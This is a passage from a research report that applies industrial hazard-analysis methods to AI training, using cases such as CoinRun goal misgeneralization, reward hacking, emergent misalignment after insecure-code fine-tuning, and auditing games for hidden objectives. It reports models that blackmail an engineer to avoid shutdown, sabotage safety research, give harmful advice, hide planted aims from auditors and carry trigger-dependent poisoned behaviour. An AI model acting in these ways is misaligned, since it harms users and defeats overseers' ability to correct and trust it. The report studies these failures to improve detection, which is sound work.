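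Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 detailed scenarios from the 22 unsafe commands, and checked the results themselves. They then used a separate instance of the model to group the scenarios into general causes. They warn that a model's help can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage. These limits suggest that a language model may not fully replace extra teams.

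A company could also have the same model do the whole analysis 20 times. The lists would differ somewhat, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Extra runs, like extra teams, would pick up some hazards that a single run misses. But all the runs use the same trained model, so a hazard that it never identifies will be missing from every list.

Agreement between runs can therefore be misleading, because the capture-recapture formula estimates only how many hazards this model tends to list when given these instructions. If two runs each list 50 hazards, with 45 in common, the formula gives a total of about 56. The two lists together contain 55, so the analysis looks almost complete. Telling the model to answer as a nurse in one run and as an engineer in the next may change what it emphasises, but it does not give the model a nurse's experience of a particular ward.

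Models from different companies would be more independent, though they learn from much of the same public text. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a language model that reviews or monitors another may share the other model's blind spots, and this presumably applies to hazard analysis too. If a company had its coding agent help write the agent's own hazard list, the company would create one of the eight hazards, in which the agent influences how people judge it.

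### What regulators and companies ask for

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance. The Code's signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

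The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a "structured process" for identifying risks. A company must list possible risks from the types in an appendix, taking into account research, past incidents and near misses. It then works out which of them its model poses and adds the risks that the Code specifies for every company. For each risk, it writes scenarios, evaluates the model, and analyses the risk with methods that are at least state of the art.

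These measures do not name HAZOP, FMEA, STPA or any similar method. Under the Code, companies start from a list of kinds of risk and check whether the model poses them, whereas HAZOP examines a system part by part. Starting from the list ensures that companies consider the kinds of risk already on it. The Code's definition of loss of control, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, mentions both misalignment and deception, so a company that follows the Code starts with misalignment already listed.

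Whether the company identifies a mechanism depends on its scenarios, and the Code requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate". One company might carry out a full STPA, while another might hold an afternoon workshop and argue that this was enough. The Code's testing requirements are stronger because they include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which could reveal a problem that no scenario covered.

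The Code requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, but the company's employees may start using the model as an agent earlier. Before that assessment, the company may have only the lighter evaluations that the Code requires throughout a model's life.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that companies' own frameworks mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. Some frameworks have changed since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company identifies and evaluates risks, and includes regular Risk Reports. In the first report under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic concentrated on a small number of catastrophic risks it considered particularly salient. Focusing on salient risks is a reasonable way to use limited time, but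 it leaves out risks that nobody has thought of yet.

Outside reviewers could help with this. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, could request external reviews of these reports and would have to approve the reviewers. Ideally, the reviewers should write their own list of hazards before they read the company's, because the consultants who checked the London hospital teams' finished lists did not notice that the lists left out missed doses.

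## A game-playing agent that learned the wrong goal

The loss-of-control studies relied on hypothetical agents with wrong goals, but researchers have also trained real ones. A well-known example plays CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level, gets past lava and moving monsters, and collects a coin at the far right.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle levels they did not see in training. A program generates an endless supply of levels. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the agent takes the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 time steps.

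In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens whatever led to reward. After 200 million time steps, the agent reliably reached the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to a random, reachable place in each level. The agent still dodged the monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level and took the coin only by accident.

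This is goal misgeneralization. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, so an agent trying to reach the end earned as much reward as one trying to get the coin. More training on the same kind of level would therefore not have helped.

### What the score conceals

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moves or jumps to the right, regardless of where the coin is, got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it had partly learned the right goal.

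Armstrong and colleagues attribute the 3.6-percentage-point difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. This is plausible, and they also found the agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it. A tester who set a pass mark of 50% would have approved an agent that did hardly better than one blind to coins.

Koch and colleagues used a more informative measure, counting how often the agent reached the end without the coin separately from cases in which it died or got stuck. The two teams' scores differ considerably because they used different baselines, so 59% is not a general rate for this failure.

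Koch and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels. The more often they moved the coin, the less often the agent pursued the wrong goal. Moving it in 2% of levels cut these failures to roughly a third. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent also learned to seek coins anywhere in a level when the coin's position varied evenly across the last fifth of each training level. Either change is easy for a developer who knows to vary the coin's position.

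### The rows a team might have written

No team seems to have run a HAZOP or an FMEA on CoinRun. We wrote the rows below as an exercise for this report, already knowing the outcome. They show what a team could have written, but a team that didn't know the outcome might have written less.

The game's designers supplied the stated intention that a HAZOP needs: "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level".

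| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTHER THAN + "agent seeks coin": it seeks something else | Training taught it another goal | It misses the coin | High scores in training | Find out what the agent seeks | Class |
| The same | The coin is at the end of every training level, so running right earns the same reward | It runs past any coin that is not at the end | None, because the usual test levels also have the coin at the end | Move the coin in some levels and count how often the agent passes it | Mechanism and test |

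The same guide word leads to both rows, but to get from the first to the second, someone has to notice that the coin is always at the end of the level in training.

A team would have had a better chance if it had also applied the guide words to the level. The designers' sentence specifies the number of coins and their location. NO gives a level without a coin, MORE gives a level with several, and OTHER THAN gives a coin somewhere else, which is the experiment Koch and colleagues ran. HAZOP could plausibly have caught this case, but mainly because the designers had included the coin's location in their description.

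The guide word MORE would have worked for another game that Koch and colleagues studied, in which an agent collects keys to open chests and only the chests bring reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers gave the agent twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. "MORE keys" would be an obvious entry if the team's worksheet had a line for the number of keys.

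One row of the FMEA starts from a part of the agent, and the other starts from a step in its training. The scores are invented.

| Part or step | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part: network that chooses the actions | Serves a goal other than the coin | Agent misses the coin | 2 | ? | 9 | ? |
| Step: generate the training levels | Coin is always at the end | Agent can earn full reward by running right | 2 | 10 | 9 | 180 |

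The question mark is there because nobody had figures for how often training produces a wrong goal. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) describes the same difficulty in an FMEA of a clinical process, where the scores are subjective because reliable data are often missing. The occurrence score for the training step is easy to assign because every level has the fault.

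Severity is only 2 because this is a game. The product of 180 would fall below a cut-off of 200, so a team that had found the flaw might still not have fixed it. The same flaw in the warehouse robot that follows yellow doors would have a severity of 7, which would raise the product to 630.

A catalogue of known failures would help with the first row of each table. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an FMEA for AI that includes shortcut learning among its model failures. In shortcut learning, a model relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer. A team using the catalogue would probably write down shortcut learning as a class of failure, but it would still have to find the particular shortcut.

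### A goal that appears on no drawing

In every training level, an agent that runs to the right-hand end does what the designers asked, so a HAZOP team has no deviation to record until someone describes a level the designers had not considered.

Sometimes developers have not decided exactly what they want an agent to do. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze. When they then let it choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always went to the star. This is a fault if the developer wanted gems but not if the developer wanted yellow things, and "find the yellow gem" doesn't specify which. A HAZOP would at least give a team a reason to decide before training.

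Starting from parts can also fail, because the goal may not be in any one of them. An FMEA could list both the CoinRun agent's "actor", which chose the actions, and its "critic", which estimated future reward and helped to train the actor.

Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there. But the actor continued through the wall all 114 times it got there.

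The critic had apparently learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to keep moving right. An analyst who inspected only the critic would have found a wrong goal, but not the one that guided the agent's behaviour.

A bigger obstacle is that a team may not list every feature the agent could have learned to follow. Koch and colleagues point out that complex environments commonly contain stand-ins for the intended goal. Suppose a team lists 30 features that accompany the reward in every training level. The agent might have learned to respond to any of their 435 pairs or 4,060 groups of three. The team can check for this without thousands of tests by varying all 30 features at random and seeing whether the agent still gets the coin. But a 31st feature that nobody listed might stay the same in every test, and the team could then miss the agent's reliance on it.

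According to Koch and colleagues, an agent is more likely to learn a stand-in goal that is simpler than the intended goal, easier to predict or rewarding more often along the way. "Keep moving right" is simpler than "find the coin", so a team that ranked its list of possible stand-ins by these criteria would probably have tested it early.

New guide words might help too. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) warns that the existing ones are unproven for machine learning and might miss some deviations. A team could try adding ALWAYS WITH, which would mean asking what else is true whenever each item in the stated intention is present. For the coin, one of the first answers would be that it is at the end of the level. But *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that there is no systematic way to adapt guide words to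 a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever does it.

Software can help detect a wrong goal. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary method in which their agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without information about when it had earned a reward. The method produced two candidate goals, the coin and the end of the level, and a person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method in effect identified the cause in the second HAZOP row, but only because somebody had supplied levels in which the coin was not at the end.

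The training methods in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also depend on having levels that separate the intended goal from its stand-in. They favour levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, which tend to be the levels that separate the two goals. In a game with cheese in the corner of a maze, the agent learned the right goal even when only 1% of the available levels separated them. If none did, a program that only selected from existing levels could not find any.

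### Listing the steps of training

As with the warehouse robot, a team can list the steps that produced the learned goal even if it cannot list the goal itself. For CoinRun, these steps include generating the levels, setting the reward, deciding when a level ends and choosing the test levels.

The choice of test levels deserves its own row. The game's designers drew the training and test levels from the same generator, so the rule that put the coin at the end also kept the tests from revealing the problem. This was a common-cause failure, like the missing padlock at Buncefield, which would have disabled a second switch as well.

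In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models. They analyzed how training data is prepared, how the model is combined with other models in a product, and how artists use it. To inform the analyses, they held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who developed or evaluated such models. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. The researchers found a broad range of failures without detailed knowledge of the model.

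Their work shows that analysing the process is practical, but it is less informative about learned goals. They focused on social and ethical risks and did not analyse how developers evaluate a model. They also warn that the results can vary drastically with the scope of the analysis. A team that examined only training data might never look at the reward.

### Goblins in the reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces several language models' odd habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures to a training reward that happened to favour it. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Mentions of gremlins also became more common, as did later mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

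Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had trained its models to adopt using a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded these mentions. When it compared answers to the same problems, the reward tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

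This fault differs from the one in CoinRun, where the reward was correct. Koch and colleagues distinguish the two by how well the agent scores on its reward. A model with a badly specified reward scores well while behaving in an unintended way, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly once the coin had moved. A team listing hazards still faces much the same problem, because in both cases something superficial coincided with what the developers wanted.

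Here are two rows that a team might have written about this training, again as an exercise:

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward playful answers | The reward favours a superficial feature of playful writing | The model overuses that feature | Compare the words in high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same request |
| Reuse the model's answers as training data | A habit from one personality gets into the data for all of them | The habit appears where nobody asked for it | Track distinctive words with and without the personality |

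Writing the first row would not have required unusual foresight. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that as developers use more reinforcement learning, they have begun to encounter reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly.

A team would probably not have thought to write "goblins" in the failure mode column, but it wouldn't have needed to, because the test in the first row would find the favoured word whatever it was. OpenAI's investigation used essentially the same comparison after users and employees had noticed the problem. A row can therefore lead to a useful test without describing a complete mechanism, if the test is a search. The search still covers only the features that someone chose to count. Counting how often each word appears would find "goblins" but not a tendency to agree with the user, unless that tendency came with distinctive words.

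The second row shows the increase that OpenAI found harder to stop. Mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions, although only answers with those instructions had earned the reward. OpenAI says training spread the habit, partly because the model's own answers went back into its training data. Mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The habit that spread was mostly comic, unlike the behavior of the models that became broadly harmful after narrow training.

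Reviewing a list of training steps may not always reveal one faulty step. Anthropic investigated its own training after Claude Mythos 5 showed biased reasoning, but could not identify a single root cause.

### Looking for failures without a list

GPT-5.1 also sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this "calculator hacking", classifies it as a form of reward hacking, and reports that it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour the company tracked in these models.

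Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method that does not require anyone to think of such a habit beforehand. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had a new model write a replacement. They then ran an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements. They found that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. They acknowledge that this is limited evidence, because it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common and which they already knew about.

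The method was less reliable at predicting how often calculator hacking would occur. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. Rare failures are also easy to miss, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

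Williams and colleagues also recognise that old conversations may not reveal the risks of a model's new abilities. Similarly, the CoinRun agent would look perfect if it were tested on a million old levels, all with the coin at the end. Replaying conversations can reveal a misleading coincidence that already breaks down in ordinary use. But if the coincidence holds until the model gets new tools or a new kind of work, somebody still has to think of a test that breaks it, as moving the coin does in CoinRun.

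## Models that turned broadly harmful after narrow training

Training can also spread behaviour far more harmful than mentions of goblins. Developers often fine-tune a finished language model for a particular job by training it further on a few thousand examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers. The requests were ordinary, such as writing a function to copy a file, but every answer contained a security flaw with no warning about it.

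The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, a pattern called emergent misalignment. It told a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman, and it claimed that AI should enslave humans.

The researchers asked eight open-ended questions many times and had another copy of GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. They counted scores below 30 as misaligned and discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original model 0%. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini showed almost no effect.

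The eight questions tended to bring out the behaviour. On a longer set that the team had fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was about 6%, according to an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025) with Owain Evans, who supervised the work. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how the model would answer an arbitrary question.

The team also trained models on other data to find out what caused the effect:

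| Training data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | Misaligned 20% of the time |
| Secure code for nearly the same requests | Almost never misaligned |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach a security class | Mostly normal |
| Helpful answers to harmful requests | Rarely misaligned, though the model now helps with harmful requests |
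| Number sequences written by a model told to be evil | Misaligned, mainly when the question resembles the training examples |

The security class case is the most informative of these. Because the code was the same, the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. The difference was whether the assistant appeared to be deceiving its user.

### What the researchers' survey measured

Evans's team found the effect by accident. In an earlier project, they had asked whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. The model that wrote insecure code rated its own alignment low, and Jan Betley wondered whether the rating was accurate. He asked the model a few open-ended questions, including whom it would invite to dinner, and its answers were shockingly bad and had nothing to do with code.

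Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025) quotes Evans's description of the method. Respondents read a long list of possible results, in which the real ones were mixed with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told AXRP that the respondents were AI researchers and safety researchers. His summary doesn't include their number or their ratings, so readers can't tell from it what share of experts would have expected the effect.

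Evans has since described the survey more loosely, as asking whether people could predict the result. That would have been harder, because the respondents were shown the result and only had to rate it. A team doing a hazard study has to think of the result on its own. Experts who were surprised to see it on a list would probably not have come up with it unprompted.

But hazard teams often write down events they consider unlikely, so a respondent could have found this effect surprising and still thought it worth testing for. The survey is therefore good evidence that the effect went against experts' intuitions, but weaker evidence that a structured exercise would have missed it.

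Running the survey before publication was still wise, because a number of people said afterwards that they had expected the result. Mowshowitz thinks most of them were misremembering. He gives some credit to Colin Fraser, who had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. That prediction was correct but too general to identify this particular failure, since it would apply equally well to a model that became rude or started writing shorter answers.

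A referee for *Nature* also thought that earlier work readily explained the effect. Other researchers had found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses requests, so narrow training might switch off refusals everywhere. The researchers reply in the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that helping with a harmful request is different from giving a harmful answer to a harmless one. Their reply is convincing, because the model they had trained to help with harmful requests seldom gave harmful answers to harmless ones. The referee also proposed this explanation after reading the result, and the researchers write in the paper's supplement that they know of nobody who predicted this kind of behaviour.

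### An empty column in the worksheet

Suppose a team had held a HAZOP before this fine-tuning. These rows, written with hindsight, show what it might have listed:

| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Test | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE + "insecure code": the model also writes it for real customers | The training examples contain flaws | Customers run vulnerable programs | Scan the model's code for flaws | Mechanism and test |
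| LESS + "general ability": answers get worse outside coding | The training covers only one task | Confused answers | Repeat the general benchmarks | Mechanism and test |
| AS WELL AS + "learns to write insecure code": it learns something else too | ? | ? | Ask about unrelated subjects before and after training | Class, with a test that searches |

Almost any team would write the first row. The second is nearly as obvious, and Evans himself first suspected that the fine-tuning had simply broken the model.

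The guide words also lead a team to the third row, but they don't help fill it in. In CoinRun, a team could have found the cause in the designers' description of where the coin was. Here, nobody knew how training on a badly written file-copying function could lead a model to praise Hitler. Without a cause or a consequence, the team would have had little reason to keep the row, let alone run the test.

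The test would have worked. If each answer has a 6% chance of being misaligned, 50 answers have a 95% chance of including at least one that is. Evans told AXRP that the effect was not hard to discover and that even the original GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4o, might have shown it.

Chemists have a similar problem with reactions that nobody has seen. A HAZOP team might ask what happens if a cleaning fluid gets into a tank AS WELL AS the usual contents. If no chemist knows that the two liquids react, the team will leave the consequences column empty or write "contaminated product". But a laboratory can warm a few grams of the mixture and measure how much heat it gives off, which can reveal a dangerous reaction even if nobody can explain it.

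Chemists know which types of compound tend to be unstable, which helps them choose what to test. AI developers had no such guide to fine-tuning data before this discovery. Small trials can also mislead in both fields. A few grams of liquid lose heat much faster than a full tank, and a developer who fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the insecure code to save money would have seen almost nothing wrong.

### Why the harm spreads

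The leading explanation concerns the "assistant", the normally helpful and honest character whose words a chatbot produces. Slipping flaws into a beginner's code is malicious, so the original assistant would rarely do it, and training has to make it more likely. Training could do this by teaching the model to be malicious only when writing code, or by making the assistant's whole character more malicious.

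In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans suggests that the broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one, because the text that models learn from contains many characters who are bad in general but hardly any who sabotage Python programs and are otherwise kind.

This would explain why a request from a security teacher makes such a difference, since an assistant who grants it is not being malicious. It may also explain why larger models are more susceptible. A model has to recognise that there is a flaw and that the user doesn't know about it before the examples can look malicious.

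Betley and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside models that they called a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, and it then became active on questions unrelated to code. The effect also appears in models without safety training, so it is not just a reversal of that training.

Evans says the explanation is incomplete. For example, nobody can fully explain why the same model names leading Nazis as dinner guests on one occasion and Gandhi on the next.

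A team can fill in the third row even with an incomplete explanation. The cause becomes "the examples show an assistant harming a user who trusts it", which applies to much more than code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

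A model can also become broadly harmful without anyone writing bad examples to train it on. Evans describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became deceptive in other ways, and when researchers used it for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

### Predicting and preventing it

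Prediction has improved somewhat. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any narrow training. From these recordings they could partly predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be after the training. A team could use such a method to choose which questions to ask, but the team would first have to know that it was looking for misalignment, and would need questions that revealed it.

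Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that researchers do not understand language models well enough to predict how fine-tuning will change them.

Mixing harmless examples into the training data can prevent broad misalignment, but the amount required depends on the subject. According to the peer review file, OpenAI's researchers found that insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the examples to cause broad misalignment, while 25% was enough for bad medical advice. A 50% limit on harmful examples, based on the coding result, would therefore have been too high for medical advice.

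Mixing harmful training data with normal data can also hide the problem. Evans's team trained a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they also contained something poisonous. A tester who never mentioned the sea would have approved the model, because it gave sensible advice on making money quickly. But when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

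Evans told 80,000 Hours that two other remedies have the same weakness. One is to train the model on good examples afterwards, and the other is to tell it during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting. With either remedy, the model looks almost fully aligned on basic questions, but the misalignment returns in contexts that resemble the original data. A team that knows this can test the model better by asking questions on the subjects and in the format of every dataset used in training.

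### Teaching reasons instead of answers

If bad behaviour spreads from a narrow set of examples, perhaps good behaviour does too. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic, called the discovery possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far for roughly this reason. Evans is warier, because models often generalise in unexpected ways.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide some evidence on both sides. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests:

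| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the AI advises users about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The last set was only one twenty-eighth the size of the one above it and looked far less like the tests, because the AI gave advice instead of acting. The model trained on it also did better in a wider automated assessment of its behaviour. In another experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

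Training on cases that resembled the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not in separate audits. A team working from a list of hazards could similarly write "blackmails an engineer", train the model until it stopped, and mark the hazard as resolved while the wider fault remained. The training would also make the test that had revealed the fault unreliable.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem mainly to a gap in the safety training. The training consisted almost entirely of conversations, although people had begun using the models as agents. An FMEA of the training process could plausibly have caught this, because choosing the situations for safety training is an obvious step in that process, and a team could have compared those situations with how customers used the model. The remedies would have been much harder to predict, and several surprised the researchers. One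 was to add tools to the training conversations even though the model had no use for them.

### What one discovery adds to the list

Hazard lists improve with experience. Nobody had a row for emergent misalignment in 2024, but any competent team can now write "After training on harmful answers, test for harm on unrelated subjects." It is worth having, as applying it to some later findings shows:

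| Training data | Result | Would the new row catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | Broad misalignment | Yes |
| Recipes that are poisonous only if they contain fish | Misalignment when the sea comes up | Only if a test question mentions the sea |
| Bird names that people used in the 19th century | The model behaves as if it were the 19th century, with sexist views to match | No, because the data looks harmless |
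| Number sequences written by a model that likes owls | A related model comes to like owls | No, because the numbers seem to have nothing to do with owls |

Evans's team discovered the effect of the bird names by accident too. It surprised them even though they had already found emergent misalignment and had a good explanation for it. That explanation did help with a different experiment, in which they deliberately trained a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music. The model then called itself Hitler and expressed his political views.

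Past results can also lead a team to overlook a hazard. GPT-4o rarely gave misaligned answers after training to help with harmful requests, so a team might reasonably have left such models off its list of hazards. But Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's "helpful-only" models, which the company uses internally to measure dangerous abilities, turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which Anthropic had not intended or noticed at first. The two results are compatible because the models and training differed, but the GPT-4o result was a poor basis for ruling out misalignment in Anthropic's models.

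Nor does a record of past failures help if nobody consults it, as with the missed doses in the London hospitals.

A more general row would catch more: "After any training, compare the model's answers with its earlier ones on as many subjects as possible." This check does not depend on whether the data looks harmful, so it could reveal the 19th-century views and perhaps the preference for owls. It takes more work, and somebody has to decide which of the many differences matter. It could also miss a change that appears only in a context nobody tried, or one that the model conceals.

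## Independent teams search models for a hidden objective

To measure how well people find concealed aims, researchers can train a model to have a secret aim and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can work it out. This is called an auditing game, and it is a practice version of an alignment audit (an investigation of whether a trained model has unintended aims).

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known auditing game. Four teams took part, which makes it the closest AI counterpart to the exercise in which seven teams analysed one ammonia store. Unlike that exercise, the game had a known right answer, so it measured validity directly.

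The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions, all because of a single hidden motive. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) calls this motive reward-model sycophancy, meaning that the model tried to get high scores from the programs that rate answers during training. The researchers had also trained it to hide this motive.

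Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One successful approach used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is a good result, but four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The agreement between the three successful teams is not additional evidence, because there was only one right answer. The teams also knew that something might be wrong with the model, whereas a company auditing its own new model may have no particular reason to suspect a problem.

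### The same model in a HAZOP

Nobody seems to have tried a HAZOP or an FMEA on this model. With hindsight, a team that did so before training might have written these rows:

| Entry | Test | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| OTHER THAN + "intended goal": the model has a hidden objective | ? | Class |
| Step "choose the training data": some of the data teaches an unwanted aim, and later training teaches the model not to admit it | List the model's odd habits, then search the data for anything that would explain them | Mechanism and test |

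Neither row identifies the model's aim, and no guide word could have led a team to it. A team could list many possible aims without thinking of "please the reward models". The auditors had a large advantage because they could question the trained model and find clues that no drawing or plan contains, such as chocolate in a recipe.

A desk exercise that produced the second row would still have been useful, because it would have given the company a reason to keep its training data searchable and let auditors use it. In earlier experiments with this game, according to Anthropic, the interpretability tools that worked did so by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it.

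An FMEA could also mislead a team by listing chocolate in recipes and requests for tips in separate rows. The company might then remove every listed habit but leave the motive in place, as with training against the blackmail tests. The game guards against this mistake because an auditor wins only by identifying the motive behind all the habits.

### Pooling many automated audits

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can restart an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the same game. A later experiment gave auditors a new tool but no training data.

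| Automated auditor | Access to the training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools | Yes | 13% |
| Many such agents, with their findings combined | Yes | 42% |
| Auditor with a tool that puts the model's internal activity into words | No | 12–15% |
| Auditor with other interpretability tools | No | Under 3% |

The single agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This tripled the success rate, which is strong evidence that pooling findings helps. But the gain is smaller than independent investigations should produce. If each has a 13% chance of success, the formula for adding teams gives a 43% chance that at least one of four succeeds, and a 75% chance for ten.

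The shortfall has two likely causes. The agents all used the same model, so they may have fixated on the same wrong ideas. The agent that combined their findings also had to recognise the one correct motive among many wrong answers, whereas hospital teams that pool their lists of failures can keep every entry.

The new tool in the third row, a natural language autoencoder, uses two extra copies of the model. One copy describes the model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training favours descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions can be wrong and sometimes mention details not in the conversation, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

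Auditing without training data is harder, and it may also be more realistic, because the data that causes a natural fault may be very rare or may not exist as a separate set. The 12–15% rate is therefore more impressive than it looks next to the 42%. All these rates may somewhat overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic used this same game while developing the agents.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

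Because a single game may happen to suit a particular tool, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour using either conversations that showed it or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess.

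Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. This scoring is generous, because a real company would have to follow up on all ten guesses.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of an automated search for bad behaviour | 30.9% |
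| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a tool that gives the model many varied texts to continue | 58.0% |

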